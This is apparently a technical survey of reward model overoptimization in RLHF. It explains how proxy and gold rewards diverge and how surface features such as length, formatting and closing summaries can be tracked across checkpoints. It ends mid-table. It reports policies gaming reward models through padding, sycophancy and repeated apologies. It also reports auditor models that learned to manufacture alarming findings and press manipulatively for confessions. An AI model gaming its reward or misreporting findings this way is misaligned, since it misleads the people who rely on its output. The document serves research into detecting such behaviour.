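# Tracking surface features across RL checkpoints as a warning of reward model overoptimization

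## Proxy reward, gold reward and overoptimization

Reward model overoptimization is a failure of reinforcement learning in which a language model keeps earning more reward after its answers have stopped improving. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and then train the language model to score well with it. At first, answers improve as scores rise. Later, the language model raises its score through features the reward model overrates, such as padding, tidy formatting or a confident tone, while the quality of its answers levels off or drops.

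A surface feature is a property that one can measure from the text of a response alone, such as its length, its number of headings, how often a stock phrase occurs, or how confident the wording is. A short program can count the features that padding and formatting produce. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so they could measure these features in each copy and look for a shift that comes before the loss of quality. Whether this works depends on when quality starts to fall, and the method for finding that point comes from a 2022 experiment.

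### From preference pairs to a reward

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect people's preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against that reward model.

Each item of preference data consists of a prompt, a response that an annotator chose and another that the annotator rejected. The reward model is normally itself a language model, with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of prompt and response into a single number, r. Training relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons, in which

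P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices annotators made. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities. Raw scores from two reward models therefore have no common zero and have to be put on one scale before they can be compared.

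A reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgments, which are themselves noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) cites figures showing that annotators agree only about 60 to 75% of the time. Some developers skip the reward model and have an AI judge, a general language model with grading instructions, score each response. In both cases, the score that training maximizes is the proxy reward.

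### Optimizing the policy

The language model under training is the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. At each training step the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the optimizer changes the policy's weights so that responses with better scores than expected become more probable and the others less so. The common algorithms differ mainly in how they work out what to expect:

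- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an additional network to predict the reward, and clips each update to keep it small.
- REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one with the average reward of the others.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) also samples a group per prompt, and measures each reward against the group's mean in units of its standard deviation.

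Best-of-n selection optimizes against a reward model without training the policy. The policy generates n responses, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one is kept. Increasing n applies more optimization pressure, so the method can be used to study overoptimization and takes little compute.

RLHF usually adds a charge for straying from the starting point. In place of r, training then maximizes

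r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x under the current policy, π_ref(y|x) is its probability under a frozen reference copy, and β sets the price. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence between the two models, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). A divergence of 20 nats means that a typical response is e^20 times, or roughly 500 million times, as probable under the trained policy as under the reference. That is less dramatic than it sounds. Spread over a response of 200 tokens (word pieces), it makes each token about 10% more probable. The penalty is no longer universal: Lambert notes that many developers switch it off when they train models on reasoning tasks with checkable answers.

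A checkpoint is a saved copy of the policy at a given training step. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 steps. Each step used 64 prompts with 8 responses per prompt, for a total of about 307,000 responses per run. Every 10 steps, the policy also answered the same 500 held-out prompts. Everything that follows relies on this kind of series, in which the policy answers the same prompts at regular intervals during training.

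### An experiment with a known answer

Developers had noticed overoptimization well before 2022, but measuring it required paying people to judge responses repeatedly during training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced those people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these labels in place of human ones. A policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, then trained against one of the smaller models while the researchers recorded both scores. They set the starting policy's average to zero on each scale and gave the gold scores unit variance, so a gold reward of 1 is one standard deviation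 above the starting policy's average.

Proxy reward climbed throughout. Gold reward climbed, peaked and came down.

The gold score rises and falls smoothly only when averaged over many prompts, and on a single prompt it can vary erratically. One prompt in the best-of-n runs was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 candidates, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

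A gold model can also be wrong, and the experiment counts whatever it overrates as quality. In a forum summary of the paper, Gao added that the design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want, which plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty. Later studies have made the design somewhat more realistic. Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators and still found overoptimization. Wang and colleagues averaged two gold models from different families and checked them against judges from a third family, which agreed with the gold reward on 85 to 86% of pairs.

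### The shape of the curve

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fit the gold reward well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let a and b be positive constants, fitted separately for each method. For best-of-n,

R = d(a − b·d)

and for reinforcement learning,

R = d(a − b·log d)

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning has a known flaw near d = 0, where its slope is infinite, so it is of little use for describing the very start of training.

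Its peak takes two lines to find. The derivative of R is a − b·log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1, so gold reward is highest at

d = exp(a/b − 1)

Putting this back into the formula gives a peak gain of b·d. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d = e^1.5, or about 4.5, where the KL divergence is about 20 nats and the gold gain is about 1.8 standard deviations. The curve is broad near its peak, with a gain of about 1.7 at both 10 and 40 nats. The gain falls to zero at about 148 nats. Without a KL penalty, KL divergence in these experiments grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. This means d grew roughly in proportion to training time, so the curve over d looks much like the curve over checkpoints.

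The exponential makes the peak hard to locate in advance. In the reinforcement learning runs, a hardly changed with proxy size, while b shrank as the proxy grew. If b in the example falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the peak moves from 20 nats to about 106. A developer would need a good estimate of b to know where to stop, and estimating b requires measuring gold reward.

More preference data increases the achievable gold reward, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold gain they could reach grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises by only 40% over that 500-fold increase in data. However, they optimized by selecting or reweighting sampled responses rather than by training a policy.

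The KL penalty is not a full solution to overoptimization either. In Gao and colleagues' runs, it acted like early stopping. The policy settled at a smaller KL distance from the initial policy, but its gold reward at any given distance was no better. They warned that this result may depend on their settings. Coste and colleagues eliminated overoptimization with the penalty alone, at β = 0.2, but the final policy was clearly worse.

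A flawed proxy does not always make gold reward peak and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the gold reward plus a constant ranks every response correctly, so best-of-n selection does no harm. A proxy's errors do harm when they favour the responses that optimization makes more common. With a normal KL penalty, gold reward may also stall rather than fall. In one run by Wang and colleagues, it peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat to step 600 while proxy reward kept rising. Across their combinations of policy and reward model, 41 to 66% of the gain in proxy reward by the end of training had no matching gain in gold reward. The term overoptimization therefore covers both stalls and falls in gold reward while proxy reward keeps rising.

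### Why look at the text

Outside such experiments, gold reward is missing or expensive. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical questions, with a cheap AI judge as the proxy and a stronger one as gold. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, so they used it only for evaluation every 20 steps. In the main run, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72% and so gave no reason to stop the run.

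The standard training dashboard plots reward and KL divergence, and neither curve shows the decline in gold reward, according to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026). The paper adds that production teams often omit a separate gold evaluation or run it only on the final checkpoint.

The policy's responses are always available, because it has to generate them to train. Sometimes the exploit is easy to see in them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy apologized more and more until training collapsed, and counting apologies at each checkpoint would presumably have revealed the problem. Other exploits are harder to count. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists verbosity, sycophantic agreement and made-up reasoning as strategies that together make proxy reward diverge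 from true reward, but a word count can detect only verbosity.

A surface feature can change while quality falls without predicting the fall. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained with GRPO on legal questions lost 43 percentage points of accuracy while its answers grew by 86 words and filled up with citations and legalese. But accuracy on a small test set was already dropping between steps 15 and 45 of 476, over the same checkpoints at which a score for lawyerly style was rising, so on these figures the style score gave no advance warning.

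The founding experiment cannot settle this question because it tracked scores and included little analysis of the writing. When a reader of the forum summary asked whether the responses had changed in kind under heavier optimization, the team replied that it had not done much qualitative analysis. Filling that gap requires comparing gold reward with a feature trajectory, which is the average value of a feature at successive checkpoints on the same prompts. An early warning is a change in the trajectory that triggers an alarm, under a rule fixed beforehand, before gold reward starts to fall. Identifying when that fall starts also needs a careful rule, because the top of the gold reward curve can be very flat.

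To be a useful warning, a surface feature must change before gold reward starts to fall and stay stable in healthy runs. Answers also get longer and better organized when training goes well, sometimes because the longer answer is better, and a warning that appears in every run doesn't help a developer decide when to stop.

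## Finding the step at which proxy and gold reward part

To test whether a surface feature gives early warning, a researcher has to know when the trouble began. The lead time of an alarm is the number of steps between it and a later event, and experimenters have at least three events to choose from:

- the gold peak, which is the step at which smoothed gold reward is highest
- the first step at which the gap between proxy and gold reward passes a chosen threshold
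- the step after which most new proxy reward has no matching gain in gold reward

The reported step of divergence and the step at which accuracy starts to fall can be hundreds of steps apart in a single run. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training runs, puts the split between training reward and held-out accuracy at step 1302. But in its own timeline, accuracy fell from about 27% to 20% between steps 500 and 1000 while the training score rose. An alarm at step 1100 would be about 200 steps early by the reported step and at least 100 steps late by the timeline.

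### Putting both scores on one scale

Reward models differ in the spread of their scores as well as in their zero point. Suppose that over 200 steps the average proxy score rises from 2 to 6 and the average gold score rises from −1.0 to −0.6. The proxy seems to have gained ten times as much, but its scores may simply be more spread out. The usual fix is to score one fixed reference set of responses with both models, and then to express every later score in standard deviations from that set's average:

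z = (score − reference average) / reference standard deviation

If the reference set consists of the starting policy's responses, with a standard deviation of 4 for the proxy and 0.5 for gold, the gains become 1.0 and 0.8. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) shows that two reward functions that differ only by a constant and a positive multiplier become identical after standardizing, as they should, since they rank policies the same way. The reference set has to stay fixed during the run, because standardizing afresh at every checkpoint would set both averages to zero and leave the curves flat.

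A threshold on the gap between raw scores can fail to show when they diverge. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the gap between the weaker judge and the stronger one widened from 29 to 44 percentage points, so a threshold of 20 points would have been exceeded from the start. Yang and colleagues do not interpret the size of the gap, because the stronger judge also makes errors. They look only at whether the two curves move in opposite directions.

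### Rent and the capture index

Wang and colleagues take two measures from economics, where rent is income that reflects no matching contribution. With z_p for standardized proxy reward and z_g for standardized gold reward,

rent = z_p − z_g

capture index = 1 − (gain in z_g) / (gain in z_p)

where both gains cover the same span of training. A capture index of 0 means that gold reward gained as much as proxy reward. At 1, gold reward gained nothing, and above 1 it fell. They also measure the fall in gold reward from its peak to the end of training.

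Here is an invented run, with both scores already standardized:

| Step | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Rent | Capture index since step 0 | Capture index since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 300 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| 400 | 1.50 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 1.25 |
| 500 | 1.60 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 2.00 |

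Gold reward peaks at step 300 and has fallen by 0.15 by step 500. The two rewards part before that peak. Between steps 200 and 300, proxy reward rises by 0.3 and gold reward by only 0.1, so two thirds of the proxy gain is already unmatched. The peak is a late sign of the split because gold reward keeps rising as long as real improvements outweigh the damage. The capture index measured from step 0 is even later, passing 0.5 only after step 400, because it includes the good early gains.

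The experimenter can shift the step, within limits, by choosing a different threshold on rent. Thresholds of 0.15, 0.3 and 0.5 give steps 200, 300 and 400. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces this freedom by applying 12 pairs of thresholds, each with one for the reward gap and one for a visible shortcut in the responses, and taking the most frequent step.

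Suppose a length alarm goes off at step 250. That is 50 steps before the gold peak and 150 steps before rent reaches 0.5, but 50 steps after gains in proxy reward became mostly unmatched by gold reward. The gold peak is the natural reference for a developer deciding when to stop, since the checkpoint there is the best of the run. For a researcher asking whether a feature responds to exploitation, the start of mostly unmatched gains is more relevant. Ideally, a study would report lead time relative to both.

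The capture index for a single interval is sensitive to small errors because its denominator is the proxy gain, which shrinks as training slows. In the last row, the proxy gain is 0.1, so an error of 0.05 in the gold gain would change the index by 0.5. Wang and colleagues compute the index only when the proxy gain is at least 0.25, which would exclude the last two intervals here.

A positive index also doesn't prove exploitation, because random error alone can produce one. If proxy and gold scores correlate at 0.7 and the relation is linear, responses selected to score 1 standard deviation higher on the proxy will average only 0.7 standard deviations higher on gold, which gives a capture index of 0.3. Wang and colleagues' proxies correlated with gold at about 0.71, and best-of-n selection against them gave indices between 0.24 and 0.37, roughly as this argument predicts. An increase in the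 index is therefore better evidence of exploitation than a positive value.

### Flat peaks

Gold reward at a checkpoint is an average over a limited number of prompts, so chance accounts for part of every rise and fall. A parabola through the invented gold scores at steps 200, 300 and 400 peaks near step 317 and stays within 0.02 of its peak for about 50 steps on either side. If the researchers use the same 500 prompts at every checkpoint, and the change in gold reward between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, the standard error of the average change is 0.5/√500, or 0.022. They could not reliably distinguish the gold reward at step 270 from that at step 317. If they used new prompts each time, and gold reward had a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, the standard error would be about 0.063.

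Picking the checkpoint with the highest raw score exaggerates the drop that follows, since it tends to select a checkpoint that was lucky. Wang and colleagues simulated runs in which gold reward never fell, and the measured drop from the raw maximum still averaged 0.09 standard deviations. They then took checkpoints 50 steps apart, averaged each score with its two neighbours, and subtracted the mean of the last three scores from the highest smoothed one. This cut the false drop to 0.02. The correction matters a great deal because the drops they measured in their main runs were between 0.00 and 0.10.

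Smoothing needs closely spaced checkpoints. In the invented run, where they are 100 steps apart, the same procedure shrinks the fall from 0.15 to about 0.02, because the last three scores include the peak. Smoothing also uses later checkpoints to correct earlier ones, which works for dating an event afterwards but not for a live alarm.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for best-of-n and two related selection methods, expected true reward has at most one peak, so a second bump in such a curve must be noise. Reinforcement learning has no such guarantee, and some runs have no useful peak. If gold reward declines from the start, the peak is at step 0 and no warning can come before it. If gold reward is still rising at the last checkpoint, the highest score only shows where the experiment ended.

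When gold reward plateaus, a lead time measured to its peak means little. In the run by Wang and colleagues where gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, the drop after the peak was not statistically significant, so step 370 is only the highest point on the plateau. The capture index is still informative in such a run; it rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600.

A plateau can also occur without overoptimization, if the policy has run out of room to improve. A control run trained on gold reward itself can test for this. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) includes this comparison in its measure, which divides the gold gain from training on the proxy by the gold gain from training on gold with identical settings. Wang and colleagues ran such a control, and it ended at a gold reward of 2.24, against 1.67 for the ordinary runs. Outside judges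 also preferred the control's answers, so the ordinary runs had plateaued with room left to improve.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put intervals around their peak steps by resampling the evaluation prompts, but had the resources for only one training run per configuration. The intervals therefore show how precisely they located that run's peak, but a run with another random seed might peak at a different step.

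### Human raters as the reference

Early evidence of overoptimization came from human judgments. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They optimized several policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and paid labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under heavier optimization, human preference fell while predicted preference did not, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' choices. Each point on their curve of preference against KL distance is a separate policy, so the curve shows the KL distance at which quality starts to fall but not the training step.

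Human judgments are a noisy reference. The labelers agreed with one another on 72% of comparisons in the training data, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73% in a subset they labelled themselves. Taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers agreed with one another only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained policy. Comparing checkpoints near a flat peak is much like this, because neighbouring checkpoints produce similar responses.

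Separating a 65% win rate from a 62% one by two standard errors takes about 2,000 human comparisons per checkpoint. Thirty checkpoints would therefore need about 60,000, nearly as many as the 64,832 in the dataset that Stiennon and colleagues released. Labelers' standards may also shift over the weeks this takes. To check for drift, Stiennon and colleagues repeated one fixed comparison, between their baseline model and the human-written summaries, in most batches. The preference rate stayed constant within noise.

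### Models and verifiers as the reference

A gold reward model removes this cost, along with a kind of noise that human data would have. Coste and colleagues' 2023 experiment put some of that noise back by flipping labels in the proxies' training data. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and their proxies between 7 million and 1.3 billion. The noise made overoptimization harder to prevent. Best-of-n selection by the average score of five proxies overoptimized only when the labels were noisy, while selection by the lowest of the five scores did not overoptimize in either case. The gold scores had no added noise, so these experiments can locate the step at which proxy and gold reward part more precisely than human raters could.

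A single gold model may have quirks, so some researchers combine several from different families. The two in Wang and colleagues' experiment, built on Qwen and Llama models, correlated at 0.925 on the starting policies' responses and agreed on 91.4% of pairs. A judge from a third family, Claude Haiku 5.5, agreed with their average on 87% of the pairs it decided, or about 79% if undecided pairs count as half. These agreement rates are higher than the 73% for human researchers, though the tasks were different. High agreement among models can mean that they are less noisy than people or that they make the same mistakes. Agreement may also be lower on the unusual responses that a heavily optimized policy writes, and those responses determine the step at which proxy and gold reward part.

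Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three large models from different companies. The policy trained against a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge checks one by one. The panel credited a criterion only when all three members did. When checked against human graders, each member had a macro-F1 (an accuracy score that weights met and unmet criteria equally) of 79 to 81, about the level at which human graders agree with each other. The team also checked its medical runs on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with physician-written criteria. With a weak training judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. This is useful confirmation because the score came from outside both the training judge and the panel.

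On tasks with checkable answers, gold can be a verifier, which isn't swayed by headings or length. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared a verifier with a gold model on 500 maths problems, using best-of-n selection from up to 1,024 responses per problem. For each of 14 reward models, they divided the area between the proxy and gold curves by the area under the gold curve. (For the invented run, with steps on the horizontal axis, this ratio is 0.52.) They then measured how well 16 tests of reward models predicted the ratio. With one policy, the results were nearly identical whether gold was a strong reward model or plain accuracy, but with another the squared correlations differed by up to 0.11. A good gold model can apparently replace a verifier for comparing proxies in maths. Because the ratio summarises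 a whole curve in one number, the result doesn't show whether both would give the same peak.

Accuracy measured with a verifier is also noisy, because each answer is scored only as right or wrong. *Better Call Reward* reports an early drop in accuracy from 50% to 44% and then 33%, measured on 84 test questions. The standard error of each figure is about 5 points, so the first drop could easily be chance, but the whole decline probably isn't. The paper also tracks a rolling correlation between proxy reward and accuracy during training, which stayed near zero and often dipped below it. This is good evidence that the proxy was bad, but it doesn't identify a step at which the two scores diverged, since they were hardly connected to begin with.

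### Biases that gold and proxy share

Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in the judge cannot make gold reward fall while proxy reward rises. A judge that always scores 10 points too high raises the gold curve by 10 points everywhere and does not move the peak. They add that this does not rule out the effect coming from a judge whose errors change as the policy changes.

Surface features can produce that kind of error. Suppose that responses in the invented run get steadily longer and that the gold model overvalues length, which inflates its score by another 0.15 every 100 steps. Without this inflation, the scores from step 0 to step 500 are 0, 0.35, 0.50, 0.45, 0.25 and 0. True quality peaked at step 200, so the length alarm at step 250 came 50 steps late, although it had seemed 50 steps early when judged by the gold scores. By step 500 the policy was no better than at the start.

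If the proxy overvalues length by the same amount as the gold model, the two errors cancel in the subtraction and the damage doesn't show up as a gap between the rewards. Conversely, a gold model that penalizes length unfairly would create a gap whenever responses grew, and length would then look like an excellent predictor of overoptimization. A test of surface features therefore needs a gold reward whose bias for or against those features is known. In one such check, Wang and colleagues report that the shorter response won 55.6% of their gold-labelled pairs, so their gold reward did not favour length overall.

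Mahmoud and colleagues found a shared bias in their medical run with a strong training judge. The judge's scores and the panel's scores tracked each other closely throughout, but both the judge and the panel used the same rubric. Judges using the rubric preferred the final policy to the original model on 86% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the original on 78%. On a 7-point scale, the trained policy had gained about 1 point for completeness but lost nearly 3 for conciseness and about 1 each for relevance and factual correctness. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things a response should contain, and the responses had become much longer. A researcher who relied on the panel alone would have classified the run as healthy and any length alarm as false.

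Length also affects human ratings to some extent. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that differences in length explained about a third of their larger feedback-trained model's advantage over its supervised counterpart. They point out that longer summaries can cover more, so some of the preference for them may be justified. Separating the justified part from the rest requires comparing summaries of equal length.

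### When the reward model changes

All of these steps come from training one policy against one proxy. In practice, developers often use iterated RLHF, in which they collect new preferences on the latest policy's responses, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds of this with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round as the reward model was retrained on responses it had scored too highly. In the first round, gold reward fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, while in later rounds it stayed positive even at that divergence. Most methods gained little after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth.

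The point where gold reward peaks in one round is therefore a poor guide to where it will peak in the next, and an alarm calibrated on the first reward model may go off too early on later ones. Average scores may also make the later rounds look better than they are. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores and found that they diverged again at high KL divergence in every round, even those where the averages stayed fairly close.

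Missing the step at which proxy and gold reward diverge in an early round can harm later rounds. The most robust approach was to restart each round from the original policy and train the reward model on all the preferences collected so far. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth.

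## Measuring surface features at each checkpoint

Gold reward lets a researcher identify when a run went wrong. To test a surface feature against that point, the researcher needs a second curve, the feature trajectory. The researcher fixes a set of held-out prompts and the sampling settings, has every checkpoint answer the prompts, scores each response for the feature, and plots each checkpoint's average score with an error bar. A mistake at any step can look like drift in the policy.

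### Generating the responses

The prompts limit which features can appear. Ordinary user requests rarely contain a false premise, so they give a policy little chance to invent facts. In the rent study, Wang and colleagues therefore wrote about 300 extra questions about things that do not exist, such as the provisions of a "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act". But only the last checkpoint of each run had been saved, so they could use these questions to compare only the start and end of training.

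The sampling settings matter as much. They include the temperature (how much randomness enters the choice of each token), the limit on response length and the chat template (the markup that separates the user's turn from the model's). In the same group's follow-up, *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first sampled responses without the template. Some of the resulting measurements were too high by a factor of about 3, and the team discarded all the measurements taken without the template.

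A limit on response length can create a false trend. In the rent study, a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off 13% of the responses sampled from the public OLMo 3 model before preference training and 41% after it. Truncated responses lose their endings, where closing summaries and lists of resources appear. Raising the limit to 3,400 tokens barely changed the measured rise in formatting, but it raised the measured shares of responses with summaries, resource lists and repetition by 5 to 6 percentage points each. If responses get longer during training, a fixed limit cuts off more of them at each checkpoint, and summaries can seem to become less common when they have not.

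For models that can reason before answering, whether reasoning is on is another setting to hold constant. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, then tested whether the model had become more self-interested. The measured shift was about 1 percentage point with reasoning on and 30 points with it off. Moving an unchanged model to another server also shifted the readings by up to 3 points. It is safest to generate every checkpoint's responses in the same way and save the text, so that a detector written later can be applied to the whole run.

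### Counts, rules and judges

The simplest detectors count characters. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that mark bold text. The follow-up study counts headings and bold spans together, and counts list markers only at the start of a line. Its policies, already trained for 600 steps, averaged about 16 in each category per response. Counting gives the same result every time, but it can mistake one feature for another. A hash sign opens a heading in Markdown and a comment in Python, so a policy that writes more code can seem to write more headings.

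Pattern rules look for a phrase in a particular place. In the follow-up study, a closing summary is a final paragraph that opens with a summary phrase, and a resource list is a final list of links or references. Rules for disclaimers and self-praise work similarly, with less certain results. When the rent study's team checked its rules by hand, 87% of the sentences removed by the disclaimer rule were disclaimers, but all 20 of the matches they checked for a rule targeting text addressed to the grader were legitimate content. Checking matches by hand reveals false matches but not misses. If a policy switches from "In summary" to "The bottom line", the rule may stop matching even though the policy still writes closing summaries.

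No word list reliably identifies hedging, flattery or expressed confidence, so researchers give an AI judge a definition of the feature and ask whether each response fits it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses such a judge to detect self-praise and phrases of blessing, then measures how common the feature is among high-scoring responses. That measure depends on both how often the policy uses the feature and how strongly the feature is rewarded, so the share of all responses with the feature is easier to interpret.

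A feature's definition needs as much care as the judge. The rent study's first set of labels for factual questions put wrong answers and refusals to answer in one category, which the team had to split. After the split, a manual check of 50 labels from both versions found one borderline case. Kaplan's judge agreed with reviewers on 96% of replies that took a clear position, but it did poorly on replies based on a misunderstanding of the question. Scoring 600 replies twice gave the same label 98.5% of the time. The judge contributed only 2 to 16% of the noise in a comparison, so adding prompts would improve precision more than finding a better judge.

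Consistent errors still distort the level of a trajectory. Let θ be the true share of responses with the feature, q₁ the judge's sensitivity (the share of true cases it labels as such) and q₀ its specificity (the share of other responses it correctly leaves unlabelled). The judge then reports, on average,

p = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Suppose that q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 95%. A feature present in 3% of responses will seem to be present in 7.6%, and if it doubles to 6%, the reported figure will rise only to 10.1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the two rates from responses that people have also labelled, and then solves the equation for θ:

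θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The correction requires many labels when the feature is rare. With 100 hand-labelled negatives, a specificity estimate of 95% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, about three-quarters of the 3% rate the researcher wants to measure.

As with a gold judge, constant errors cannot create a change between checkpoints. Here they only make a real change look smaller, so a trajectory can often be read without the correction. The danger is again a judge whose accuracy changes with the policy. If specificity in the example drops from 95% to 92% because later responses are politer and the judge labels some polite responses as flattery, the reported share rises from 7.6% to 10.5% with no change in flattery. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an extreme case from a comparison of two models on biology questions. One judge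 was little better than chance at grading the first model's answers and much better at grading the second's, and a correction that assumed equal accuracy favored the wrong model with high confidence. Hand checks should therefore cover late checkpoints as well as early ones. The judge's version and instructions must also stay fixed. Because providers update models without renaming them, it helps to use a model with downloadable weights or to score all the saved responses in one session.

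### Finding features nobody listed

These detectors find only the features a researcher already suspects. To find others, the rent study's team searched for pairs of responses to the same prompt whose gold rewards differed by at most 0.15 standard deviations but whose proxy rewards were far apart. Because the two responses are about equally good, any consistent difference between them may be something the proxy overrates. Of the 228 pairs, 108 came from best-of-n samples, and the other 120 matched a policy's first answer to a prompt with its last.

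An AI judge listed the features that one response had and the other lacked, without saying which was better. The team then grouped the 2,369 descriptions into 25 categories. Structured formatting came up in 36% of pairs, and in 80% of those descriptions the response with the higher proxy reward had more of it. For closing summaries, the figures were 29% and 91%. Matching the pairs on gold reward is essential because in a pilot without it, the categories mostly described differences in quality. Even with matching, the method only identifies features that the proxy may overweight. Later tests showed that in most runs, closing summaries raised gold reward more than proxy reward.

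*RewardExplainer* (2026) does not use gold reward. It proposes explanations for a reward model's preferences in 50 pairs of responses and uses edited responses to filter those explanations. The six biases it found include redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding wording and putting numbers on uncertainty.

A different approach is to summarize the policy's behaviour throughout training, group similar summaries and look for groups that grow. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, did this at Anthropic with auditors, which are language models that question another model to uncover hidden behaviour. Under two of their reward schemes, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they had not established. A small model wrote a one-paragraph summary of the strategy in each of 81,000 transcripts. The researchers turned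 the summaries into vectors, clustered them, named each cluster by what set it apart and merged the clusters into 14 types.

They then charted the mix of types over training for five configurations. An auditor with a yes-or-no reward became aggressive and manipulative, while one rewarded for how concerning its findings looked gradually began pressing for confessions and failing outright. A word count would have missed these changes. The best auditor's mix also changed, towards controlled experiments, so a growing cluster shows only that behaviour has changed, and someone still has to judge whether the change is bad.

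Plausible descriptions of how a model has changed often fail when tested. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to play the board game Diplomacy and compared three sources of hypotheses about how its behaviour changed: AI-written summaries, single features from a sparse autoencoder, and groups of related features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, which often match recognizable concepts. A hypothesis passed if it helped AI judges tell which of two samples came from later in training. Experts had rated the hypotheses from summaries the most helpful, but only 3 of those 14 passed. The pass rate was 45% for single features and 90% for groups.

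One of those features detected duplicate messages, which the policy was sending because each message earned a small reward. The policy had also begun writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. A keyword search confirmed both behaviors, which shows that a resource-intensive search can lead to a simple detector.

### The deletion test

A feature can become more common because the reward model favours it or because it accompanies something else that does well. The deletion test separates the two by removing the feature, leaving every other character in place, and scoring the response again. The average drop in standardized reward is the feature's price:

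price of k = average of [z(x, y) − z(x, y without k)]

where z is the standardized score of response y to prompt x. Wang and colleagues applied the test to 18,537 responses that contained both headings or bold text and list markers. The table gives the average drops in standard deviations.

| Deleted | Drop in proxy reward | Drop in gold reward |
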